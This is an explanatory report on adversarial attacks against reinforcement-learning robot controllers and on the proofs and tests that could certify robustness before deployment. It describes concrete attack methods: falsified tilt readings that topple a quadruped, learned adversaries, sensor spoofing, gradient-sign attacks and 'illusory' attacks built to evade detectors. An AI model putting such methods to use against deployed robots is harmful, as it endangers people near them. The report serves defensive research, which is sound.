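# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning robot controllers and the reliability evidence needed before deployment

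## How a learned robot controller works and how its observations can be altered

Many robots now walk, balance and lift using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the network tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network, called the robot's policy, takes in an observation (sensor data or an estimate computed from sensor data) and outputs an action, usually a command to the motors. In an adversarial attack on a policy's observations, someone deliberately changes them to make the robot act badly. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2022) that such attacks developed from older ones that made machine-learning classifiers output wrong labels. Attacks on a robot's policy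 instead cause wrong movements.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had helped win the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers fed the policy false readings of the robot's tilt, together with speed commands chosen to make it fall. With tilt errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed on its feet. With errors of up to 3°, it lost its balance on flat ground, and to protect the hardware the operators stopped the test just before it fell. In simulation, it did fall. Neither the tilt errors nor the commands alone could topple it within the limits the researchers set. Even without any attack, the error in the robot's tilt estimate peaked at almost 3° on an indoor floor.

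Cases like this raise the questions of whether altered observations can cause real harm when the robot works among people rather than in a laboratory, and what evidence would justify deploying a policy that engineers have hardened against such attacks. The answers depend on how the policy learned its behavior and on the components between it and the physical world.

### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, the world is in some state *s*, which for a walking robot includes the true angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and the grip of the floor. The robot takes an action *a*, such as setting target angles for its joints. The world then moves to a new state with a probability *P* that depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. A function written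 by the designer returns a number, the reward *r*. In Demontis and colleagues' driving example, a car gains reward as it nears its destination and loses reward when it hits a guardrail.

The return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives, for every state, a probability for each possible action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

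$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor, γ, sets how far into the future rewards meaningfully affect the policy. If γ is 0.99 and the robot makes fifty decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

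The formula does not explicitly include harm. For legged robots, the reward consists largely of performance terms, such as how closely the robot follows a speed command. The formula is also an average, so a policy can score very well while failing in the rare situations an attacker looks for, which contribute almost nothing to that average.

The formula also assumes that the policy sees the state, which real robots never do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore prefer the partially observable version of the model, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the true state but may omit parts of it or get them wrong. The ANYmal policy receives 341 numbers at each step, including the speed command, the joint positions and velocities, a recent history of both, and 208 samples of the height of the ground nearby. They do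 not include the floor's grip, so the policy has to cope with it indirectly. Three of the numbers give the direction of gravity relative to the body, which tells the policy how far the robot is tilted. When the robot is upright, a 3° error in tilt shifts one of those three by about 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The state-adversarial Markov decision process models the case where an adversary picks such shifts on purpose, changing what the agent sees but not the world itself.

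### Training in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes more trials than a real robot could withstand, so engineers usually train the controller in a physics simulator. Many simulated robots follow the current policy in parallel. The algorithm works out which actions led to better returns than expected, adjusts the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats the process. The whole-body controller described in Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* has fewer than one million parameters, but it trained for decades of simulated time in three or four days.

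A simulator never matches the real world exactly. In *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe the "sim-to-real gap" as the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on hardware, and attribute it to small differences in friction, latency and sensor noise that add up. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions at random so that the policy has to work across all of them. To teach the humanoid Atlas to carry a small fridge, their team at Boston Dynamics varied the fridge's weight, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. The training loads ran from 50 to 70 pounds (about 23 to 32 kg), but the real robot then carried a loaded fridge of more than 100 pounds, with contents that shifted as it moved.

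That is good evidence that randomization helps a policy tolerate ordinary variation, but much weaker evidence that it protects against an adversary. Shi and colleagues trained one policy under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained an adversary to push with the same maximum force. The robot still fell, although it withstood larger pushes than a policy trained without randomization.

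Suppose that a robot falls only if the push lands within a particular 90° range of directions at each of twenty successive moments. Random pushes would do this about once in a trillion attempts, so training will almost never include such a sequence. An adversary that watches the robot can produce one by choosing each push in turn. Similarly, training with a lot of random error in the tilt reading may never include a 3° error in the harmful direction at every step.

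### From the world to the motors

A legged robot typically has an inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, and encoders, which measure the joint angles. It often also has a lidar or depth camera that scans the ground. A program called the state estimator turns the raw signals into quantities the policy can use, such as the body's tilt and velocity. The policy maps these to target positions for the joints, and a simple feedback controller at each joint drives the motor toward its target. Larger systems add a planning stage before the policy, and software called middleware carries messages between the parts.

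Some observations are more prone to error than others. Shi and colleagues left the joint encoders out of their attack because modern encoders have negligible errors. They attacked the tilt estimate because it depends on a noisy inertial unit and an imperfect model of the robot. Its errors also tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground, where the robot can least tolerate them.

The chain is also a loop, because a wrong observation leads to a wrong action, the action changes the robot's true state, and the next observation starts from that state. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot models, describes the same mechanism for policies that learn by imitation in *π*0.6* (2025). A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training, where a bigger mistake is more likely. Unlike an image classifier, which can misread one picture and start fresh with the next, a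 robot that has leaned too far has to recover from the lean.

### Where an attacker can reach in

The scene around the robot is the point farthest from the policy where an attacker can alter observations. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large AI models, includes printed patches that mislead a robot's vision and a specially patterned umbrella that draws a target-tracking drone closer than its makers intended. These attacks require no login or contact with the robot, but the attacker must put the object where the robot will look, and the object has to keep working as the robot moves and the viewing angle changes. Printed patches don't affect a walking robot that has no cameras, but a slippery floor still can.

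Attackers can also target the sensor signal, using sound or light that the sensor registers as a real measurement. The review's cases include acoustic signals that disturb a camera's stabilizing hardware and laser spoofing that makes objects vanish from a car's lidar data. These attacks require special equipment, a position within range, and usually some knowledge of the sensor model, but not access to the robot's software.

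An intruder with network access to the data link can read or replace messages sent between programs on the robot, or between the robot and a control station or cloud service. This access may be easy to get. Gong and colleagues cite researchers who found robots exposed to the internet whose messaging software often lacked any authentication.

The attack closest to the policy alters its input directly. The attacker writes false numbers into the observation, as with Shi and colleagues' false tilt readings. On a real robot, this generally requires running code on its computer or controlling the messages that feed the policy. Someone with that much control could often command the motors directly, which makes these experiments less convincing as a picture of a likely crime. They are still useful for measuring the policy's vulnerability, because they allow the attacker any change within a limit,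 including those that a patch, a laser or a badly calibrated sensor could produce. They can also exaggerate that vulnerability, because a change to the scene must pass through the lens and the estimator before it reaches the policy, and many of the worst combinations of numbers may have no physical cause.

### Describing an attacker

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A claim that a policy is "robust" has no definite meaning without one.

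In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate which change to the input would shift the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. Gong and colleagues add a grey-box level for partial knowledge and a no-access level for attacks such as a misleading sign. Keeping the parameters secret is a weak defence. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second network, called a learned adversary, to make a walking policy fail, and their training method did not require the policy's parameters. It did require running the adversary against that policy at length in a simulator, so a real attacker would have to obtain a copy of the policy or build a close substitute.

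Attacks on observations are usually limited in size by a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change that an attack may make or that a guarantee covers. In the ANYmal test, the bound on roll and pitch was 3° each. The researchers also limited how fast the error could change to 0.3° per 0.02-second step, so it needed 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. Rate limits matter because real estimation errors drift. An attack that flips from one extreme to the other at every step may defeat a policy in simulation without resembling any error that a real sensor produces.

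An untargeted attack tries to make the policy do worse in any way, typically by lowering its return. A targeted attack steers the robot to a particular action or state chosen by the attacker. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary only to minimize the walking reward, the robot followed its speed command poorly and strained its motors, but it did not fall. When they instead rewarded the adversary for ending the robot's upright walking, the robot fell. A test that measures only lost reward can therefore miss failures that could injure someone.

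Safety means that the robot does not expose people to an unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is the probability that it performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Security is its ability to behave as intended when someone tries to change its behaviour. A robot that walks for hundreds of hours between falls may be reliable but insecure, and safe only while a locked fence separates it from people.

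### Where robots use reinforcement learning now

Legged robots are the clearest example of learned control. ANYmal is a commercial product, and ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* credits deep reinforcement learning with the robot's ability to climb open grated stairs. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company brought a learned policy to customers' Spot robots in software version 4.0. The policy works alongside a conventional controller that predicts the robot's motion from a physical model. The company tried the policy first on a test fleet that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week. The research policies in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) make Spot run at over 5.2 metres a second, more than triple the top speed of its default controller.

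Reinforcement learning is also used to control humanoid robots. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, says deep reinforcement learning is fast becoming the dominant way to control such robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a walking controller that the company trained in simulation and moved to its robot without further tuning. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a product version of Atlas in January, with deliveries to Hyundai and Google DeepMind planned for that year.

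These accounts come from the robots' makers, and they are better evidence of where learned controllers are used than of how reliable those controllers are. Boston Dynamics reports a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours for Spot's older controller, but says only that the learned one falls less often, without giving a figure.

Much of the recent attention in robotics has gone instead to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented one that extends from a humanoid's upper body to whole-body tasks. Such models learn mainly from demonstrations, often by a person operating the robot remotely. Boston Dynamics also trained Atlas from demonstrations for the work in *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, so one robot may have learned some skills by imitation and others by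 trial and error.

Reinforcement learning is sometimes used afterwards to refine the model. Physical Intelligence trained a model with demonstrations, human corrections and then practice on the real robot, which more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and at least halved failures. The company's later *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a separate method that uses reinforcement learning for the steps that need the most precision, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Poisoned training data, hidden triggers planted in a network and malicious instructions are separate dangers from altered observations and are not covered here.

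Robots increasingly contain both kinds of network. NVIDIA combines whole-body reinforcement learning with its GR00T N1.6 model. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a second turns camera, touch and joint data into target positions 200 times a second, and a third runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure trained the third network with reinforcement learning in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. This network receives joint states and body motion but no images, so a printed patch can affect it only through the targets set by the second network, while a false reading of the body's motion reaches it directly.

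## What can be proved about worst-case observations

The false tilt readings that unbalanced ANYmal prove that a harmful attack exists within a 3° bound. Testing cannot prove that a sturdier robot has no such weakness, because nobody can try every sequence of false readings. Ruling out every attack within a bound requires a mathematical proof based on an exact description of what the attacker may do.

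### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied the description that much later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary Markov decision process: for every state *s*, a set *B(s)* of the observations that the attacker may show the policy when the world is really in *s*. The attacker is a function ν that picks one member of that set. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the world moves on from the true state:

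$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

*B(s)* usually contains every observation in which each number is within the perturbation bound ε of its true value. For the attack on ANYmal's tilt estimate, *B(s)* would contain the observations with roll and pitch each within 3° of their true values and everything else correct.

In the partially observable model, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent an attacker who studies the policy and picks the worst error for it. Another older model, the robust Markov decision process, lets an adversary choose how the world responds to the robot's actions. This suits uncertainty about the robot's mass or limb length rather than about its sensors.

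### Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy

Suppose that training has finished and the policy no longer changes. To the attacker, the policy is then just another part of the world. The attacker sees the true state *s* and picks a false observation *ŝ*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The sum runs over the actions that the policy might take on seeing *ŝ*. The attacker's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Together these make an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker's action is a false observation, so finding the best attack is a reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this problem is the strongest attack on the robot, and that the attacker gains nothing by randomizing its choices.

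The robot's worst-case return from each state, written *Ṽ*, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

A computer can solve this equation by guessing *Ṽ*, putting the guess into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.99, a thousand passes cut that error to less than 1/20,000 of its original size.

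The worst-case adversary can be computed exactly only when the computer can list all the states. ANYmal's policy takes in 341 numbers, which allows far too many combinations, so researchers approximate the solution with a learned adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed training that alternates between improving such an adversary and improving the agent. If a learned adversary lowers the return to some level, the true worst case is at least that bad. If it finds no harmful attack, that doesn't prove none exists, because a better-trained adversary might find one.

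The attacker's problem is still a Markov decision process if the attacker has a different goal, such as making the robot fall. It can also include a limit on how fast the error changes, like the 0.3° per step in the ANYmal test, if the previous error is added to its state. The set *B(s)* depends only on the current state, so it cannot express that limit.

Training a separate adversary roughly doubles the number of interactions with the simulator. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) avoid this for an attacker whose penalty grows as its errors become more unusual, instead of one with a hard limit. They prove that this attacker's expected return from each state is the negative of the robot's worst-case return. An estimate of the robot's worst-case return therefore also gives the attacker's expected return, so the attacker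 does not need to be trained separately.

### Why no policy need be best in every state

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is best from every starting state, and that policy can be one that never chooses actions at random. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that both properties may not hold under attack.

Three states form a ring, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The attacker may disguise any state as any other.

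Without an attacker, the best policy is for the agent to move when it observes state 1 and stay when it observes state 2 or 3, which gives a return of 100 from every starting state. The attacker can reduce that return to zero by showing state 2 to an agent in state 1, and state 1 to an agent in state 2 or 3, so that the agent always takes the wrong action. The table gives the worst-case return for this policy and three others.

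| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-flipping policy acts the same way whatever state it observes, so the attacker gains nothing by changing its observations. None of the eight deterministic policies does at least as well from all three states. Always staying does better from states 2 and 3, earning 100 from each. To match that, a policy must stay whenever it observes state 2 or 3. It must also stay when it observes state 1, because the attacker can show state 1 to an agent that is really in state 2. No policy is therefore best from all three states, since only always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, and it earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-flipping policy earns 50.

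A robot's designer may therefore have to decide which situations matter most, such as standing on flat ground or being halfway down a staircase. The result covers policies that use only the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies with memory in later work.

The attacker in the example is also very powerful. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) consider a weaker one in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. It can only show the policy false states that have the same best action as the true state. Against this attacker, a single best policy does exist, and it is also the best policy without an attack. Li and colleagues think this restriction holds in most practical tasks. This is more plausible for a video game with a few actions than for a walking robot, whose best joint targets shift slightly with every change in tilt.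 Training may also fail to find the ideal policy. In their tests on four simulated tasks, training against an adversary raised the worst return under attack but cut the return without an attack by 32 to 72%.

### How much return an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. It depends on how far a false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities, measured by the total variation distance *D*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. If *V* is the return without an attack and *R*max is the largest size of any single reward, the theorem states that

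$$\max_s\left\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99 the fraction is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. This printed constant is slightly too small because the proof drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the first term of an inequality it takes from earlier work on constrained policy optimization. With the factor restored, the constant is 2/(1−γ)² times the largest reward, or 20,000 times at 0.99.

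At a discount factor of 0.99, about a hundred steps matter, and at each of them the attack can cause a different action with probability *D*. In the worst case, one wrong action turns every later reward from its maximum to its minimum, which lowers the return by 200 times the largest reward. Multiplying 100 by 200 gives the constant of 20,000.

The best and worst possible returns differ by 200 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce the return by more than that. The bound is informative only when 20,000*D* is below 200, which requires *D* to be under 0.01. If rewards are never negative, the gap is half as large and *D* must be under 0.005. For the bound to guarantee that an attack lowers the return by no more than 10 points out of a possible 100, *D* would have to be 0.0005 or less.

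For a robot, a 1% shift in the distribution of actions is tiny. Suppose a policy picks one joint's target angle from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. A false observation that moves the centre of the curve by 0.0025 radians, about 0.14°, shifts the distribution by 1%. Engineers often switch off this randomness on the finished robot, so that it always uses the central value. Any change in the action, however small, then makes *D* equal to 1, and the bound is useless.

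The bound also ignores how much a small error matters in a given situation. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice because a slight misstep matters much more on the narrow one, even if the policies for crossing each bridge react equally smoothly to a false observation.

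The theorem has been more useful as a guide to training, because it gives designers a reason to penalize policies whose actions change sharply when observations change by no more than ε. Zhang and colleagues built such a penalty into several algorithms. For policies with a few distinct actions, they could also prove that no attack within ε would change some of those actions. Their method, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear part of the network with simple upper and lower limits, which produce a range guaranteed to contain every output the attacker could cause.

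They applied this to four Atari video games, with every pixel allowed to change by 1/255 of its brightness range. They proved that no attack within this limit could change any action in Pong or Freeway. The proof covered 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For networks trained in the usual way, it covered none. If no action can change in a whole game, the score cannot change either. But changing one unproved action can take the game into situations nobody has checked, so 98.4% coverage does not mean 98.4% of the score is safe.

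### Attacks designed to go unnoticed

A robot that cannot withstand every false observation might at least notice an attack and stop. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, set out to find attacks that defeat this plan. They limit how much the attack may change the statistics of what the policy experiences:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\right)\le\kappa$$

Here ρ is the distribution of the policy's observations and actions over an episode without an attack, and ρ with subscript ν is the corresponding distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they are identical. The paper writes the limit as ε, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the perturbation bound. When κ is zero, no statistical test on the policy's observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing.

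A simplified version of their one-step example shows how this can happen. A robot starts in situation A a third of the time and in situation B two-thirds of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the action that fits the situation. An attacker who always reports the wrong situation cuts the average reward from 1 to 0, but the robot then sees A twice as often as it should, which a detector would pick up over enough episodes. A subtler attacker always lies in A but lies only half the time in B. The robot then sees A in a third of episodes, as usual, but its average reward still falls to a third.

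For longer tasks, the researchers replaced the first observation with its mirror image around the typical starting state. They then fed the policy observations from a simulation that started in this false state and responded correctly to the policy's real actions. The policy's observations show a pole moving as it should while the real pole falls over.

They also trained adversaries to do as much damage as possible while staying hard to detect. The defence was a detector trained on normal episodes and set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them. They scaled observations by their largest value and let each attack change them by up to 0.2 per step. The table compares these adversaries with ordinary learned adversaries that had the same size limit but were not trained to avoid detection.

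| Simulated task | Return without attack | Ordinary attack: return | Ordinary attack: detected | Illusory attack: return | Illusory attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

Making the attacks harder to detect weakened them, but they still ruined performance in all four tasks, and the detector flagged them about as rarely as it flagged normal episodes. The mirror-image attacks, which had a much larger size limit, had more varied effects. They cut CartPole's return from 500 to 30 but Hopper's only from 958 to 679.

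The researchers also showed videos of the two simplest tasks to ten graduate-level students. The students called 81% of the ordinary attacks suspicious, but only 32% of the illusory ones, about the same as the 34% for videos with no attack. Ten people is too few to establish that humans cannot spot illusory attacks.

These results rule out relying on a detector that sees only what the attacker controls, but not detection in general. The attacker in these experiments could alter the whole observation and had an accurate model of how the system moves. An attacker who can falsify only ANYmal's tilt reading leaves the joint angles and terrain heights correct, and those may contradict the false tilt. A second inertial sensor on a separate connection would make it even harder to keep the false reading consistent with the other data. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend hardening the hardware and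 the observation channels. However, a robot's normal sensor errors can make small falsifications harder to detect. For example, an alarm set to catch tilt errors of 2° would go off on ANYmal in ordinary use.

### Certificates from added noise

If a detector may miss an attack, the designer can try to prove that the attack can do only limited harm. One method, randomized smoothing, does this by adding random noise to the observations. It came from image classification, where the classifier is run on many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and the most common answer is used.

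If the attack is small compared with the noise, most noisy versions of the attacked image could also have come from the true image. An answer that was almost certain before the attack therefore cannot become rare. This holds for any network, however large, because the argument depends only on how the noise is distributed.

The proof for image classifiers does not apply to robots because a robot's attacker can react to the noise. An attacker on an image classifier chooses one change before the noise is drawn. On a robot, the noise at the first step affects the first action, and an attacker who sees that action can choose the next change to exploit that noise. The proof requires the noisy observations to follow a bell curve shifted by a fixed amount, and over an episode they no longer do.

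Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) repair the proof in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They first show that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random, then work backwards from the end of the episode. For the worst possible combination of task and policy, only the total size of the remaining changes matters, so the attacker loses nothing by making the last change one step earlier. Repeating this moves the whole attack to the first step, before the attacker has anything to react to, and the original argument applies again.

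Let *p* be the probability that the noisy policy succeeds without an attack, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The attacker has a budget *B* for the whole episode. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success under attack})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}\le B$$

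where δ with subscript *t* is the change at step *t*. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, the formula guarantees at least 91% when *B* equals σ, 63% when *B* is 2σ and 25% when *B* is 3σ. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, including staying upright for the whole episode, so this certificate can be about falls and not just about reward.

To obtain a certificate, the designer trains the policy with noise, runs it many times with noise but no attacker, and counts the successes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. The number of episodes limits the guarantee. Even 10,000 successes in a row show only that the true success rate *p* in these runs is at least 0.9997. That guarantees success more than half the time for attack budgets up to about 3.4σ, but 99.9% of the time only for budgets below about 0.34σ.

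When the outcome is a score, the same method works on the distribution of scores. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead solves an optimization problem to find a lower limit on the average total reward.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, Mountain Car, Pong and Freeway. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed score under any attack within the budget was higher than an ordinary policy's score under one actual attack. However, the Pong test ended after a single point, or about 100 steps, and the guarantees did not extend to a full game.

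This is because the budget *B* grows with the number of steps. If an attacker makes a change of size ε at each of *H* steps, *B* is ε√*H*. For a robot that makes fifty decisions a second, an attacker who can alter one tilt angle by 3° at every step for a minute has a budget of about 164° over the 3,000 steps. To keep *B* equal to σ, the designer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 164° to the tilt reading, which would make it meaningless. With a more reasonable 3° of noise, the same guarantee covers a constant error of only about 0.05°.

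### Certifying single actions and whole episodes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed three related certificates for Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates the return for each possible action and the agent takes the highest. Their simplest certificate covers one action at a time. They average the network's estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action scores *q*₁ and the runner-up scores *q*₂, no change smaller than

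$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can alter the choice. With scores of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the certified size is 0.26σ. More noise makes σ larger but also brings the scores closer together, so each task has its own best setting.

The suitable noise level varied widely between games. Freeway policies tolerated a standard deviation of up to 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the Pong policies. With the example scores, these noise levels would give certified sizes of up to 0.26 in Freeway and 0.008 in Pong. These sizes measure the combined change across all pixels, so the change to any one pixel would usually be much smaller. In Pong, the certified size also rose and fell regularly as the ball travelled back and forth.

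Another of their certificates covers the whole episode and weakens with √*H*, as Kumar and colleagues' formula does. If the attacker can change each observation by a tenth of σ, the median score under attack over 100 steps is at least the 16th percentile of the scores without an attack. The guarantee drops to about the 2nd percentile over 400 steps and about the 0.1th over 900, which is close to the worst score seen.

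The last certificate avoids this decline by tracing every course of events that an attack of size ε could cause. At each state, the program works out which actions the attack could produce, follows each one to the next state, and repeats the process there, building a tree. The lowest score in the tree is a guaranteed minimum. For some policies, this minimum exactly matched the score under an actual attack, so no better guarantee was possible. But the method requires a deterministic game, and the tree can grow very quickly. In Pong, the method gave a useful guarantee only for small attacks and little noise.

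The tree search does better because it uses knowledge of the game. Kumar and colleagues prove that their formula is the best possible when only the success rate is known about the task. A real robot is usually less fragile than the hypothetical worst case, since a good controller corrects many errors before they build up. A proof can account for these corrections only if it includes how the robot moves.

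### Reachable sets

A robot's reachable set contains every state it could get to from a given range of starting states and errors. If the reachable set contains no dangerous state, no attack within those limits can put the robot in one.

Take a cart on a straight track that is trying to return to a mark at position 0. At each step it measures its position and moves back by half of the measured distance. If the true position is *x* and the measurement is wrong by *e*, the next position is

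$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\tfrac12(x_t+e_t)=\tfrac12x_t-\tfrac12e_t$$

Suppose the cart starts within 1 metre of the mark and the error never exceeds 0.1 metres. If the cart is within *r* metres of the mark now, it will be within *r*/2 + 0.05 metres after the next step. This bound shrinks from 1 metre to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and approaches 0.1. A person standing 1.2 metres from the mark is therefore out of reach at every step.

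The calculation allows any error at any step, so it covers an attacker who watches and reacts. It is also exact, because when the cart is at 0.1, the attacker can keep it there by reporting that it is at 0. Random errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 would do much less harm, typically leaving the cart about 0.03 metres from the mark.

The set is hard to calculate for a complicated system. Working out the range of each quantity separately is easier, but it can give limits that are far too wide, even for the cart. At the start, the position lies between −1 and 1 and the measurement between −1.1 and 1.1. If the program treats them as unrelated, it leaves out the fact that the measurement is always close to the true position. It must then allow for a cart at 1 that measures −1.1 and moves the wrong way, to 1.55. The next limit is 2.375, and the limits keep growing, although the real cart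 is stable.

For a learned policy, the program also has to find every action the network could output for a set of observations. Convex relaxation can compute ranges that contain all these actions, but they are wider than the true ranges, and the excess can build up with each time step. Walking is harder to analyze because the motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. A small difference in tilt can decide whether the foot lands now or one time step later, so the program has to follow both possibilities.

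Researchers have used reachability analysis on an underwater robot, but the noise-based certificates of Kumar and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues all concern video games and simulated tasks. The 2025 papers by Li and colleagues and by Nakanishi and colleagues advance the theory and training of robust policies but do not provide certificates for physical robots.

### What the proofs take for granted

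Each of these proofs assumes a bound on the perturbation but does not establish that the bound is right. For ANYmal, a proof that covered tilt errors of up to 3° would barely cover the errors that occur without an attack. The bound has to come from measuring the sensors where the robot will work, or from hardware that limits what an attacker can do to them.

The proofs also depend on how the robot and its surroundings behave. If the equation leaves out a push on the cart of up to 0.05 metres at each step, the true limit settles at 0.2 metres instead of 0.1. Randomized smoothing needs no equation, but it does need a success rate, and if that rate comes from a simulator, the certificate applies only to the simulated robot.

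Measuring the success rate on real robots seems feasible. Ten thousand one-minute episodes take about 167 hours, and Boston Dynamics runs its test fleet for more than 2,000 hours a week. But the robots would have to run with the noise switched on, and the episodes would have to include the floors, loads and slopes expected in use.

Finally, each proof assumes a particular way in which observations can go wrong. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter each camera frame once, when it arrives, but cannot later change the frames that the policy has stored. ANYmal's policy also uses a history of its joint readings, so a proof of this kind would not cover an attacker who could rewrite that history. Nor would it cover one who froze the sensor data for half a second, unless the resulting error stayed within the bound. A proof that allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255 also does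 not cover a printed patch, which changes a small part of the image by much more.

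## Attack experiments in simulation

Most of the evidence about attacks on learned controllers comes from simulators, where researchers can make a robot fall thousands of times without damaging it. The first experiments used video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested an attack designed for image classifiers on policies trained to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by no more than 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Changes computed for one policy often also lowered the score of another policy trained separately on the same game, though by less.

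Ordinary image files and cameras with 8-bit output represent brightness in steps of about 0.004, too coarse to record changes this small. The changes had an effect only because the researchers wrote the altered numbers directly into the policy's input.

### Gradient attacks

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which needs one calculation per time step. Let *J* measure how far the policy is from putting all its weight on its preferred action. The gradient of *J* gives the effect on *J* of a small change in each number of the observation *o*. The attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises *J*:

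$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_o J(o)\right)$$

The calculation requires the policy's parameters, or those of a substitute policy trained on the same task. It also treats the network as linear near the observation, which is only roughly true. Later attacks therefore take several smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and keep the total change within ε.

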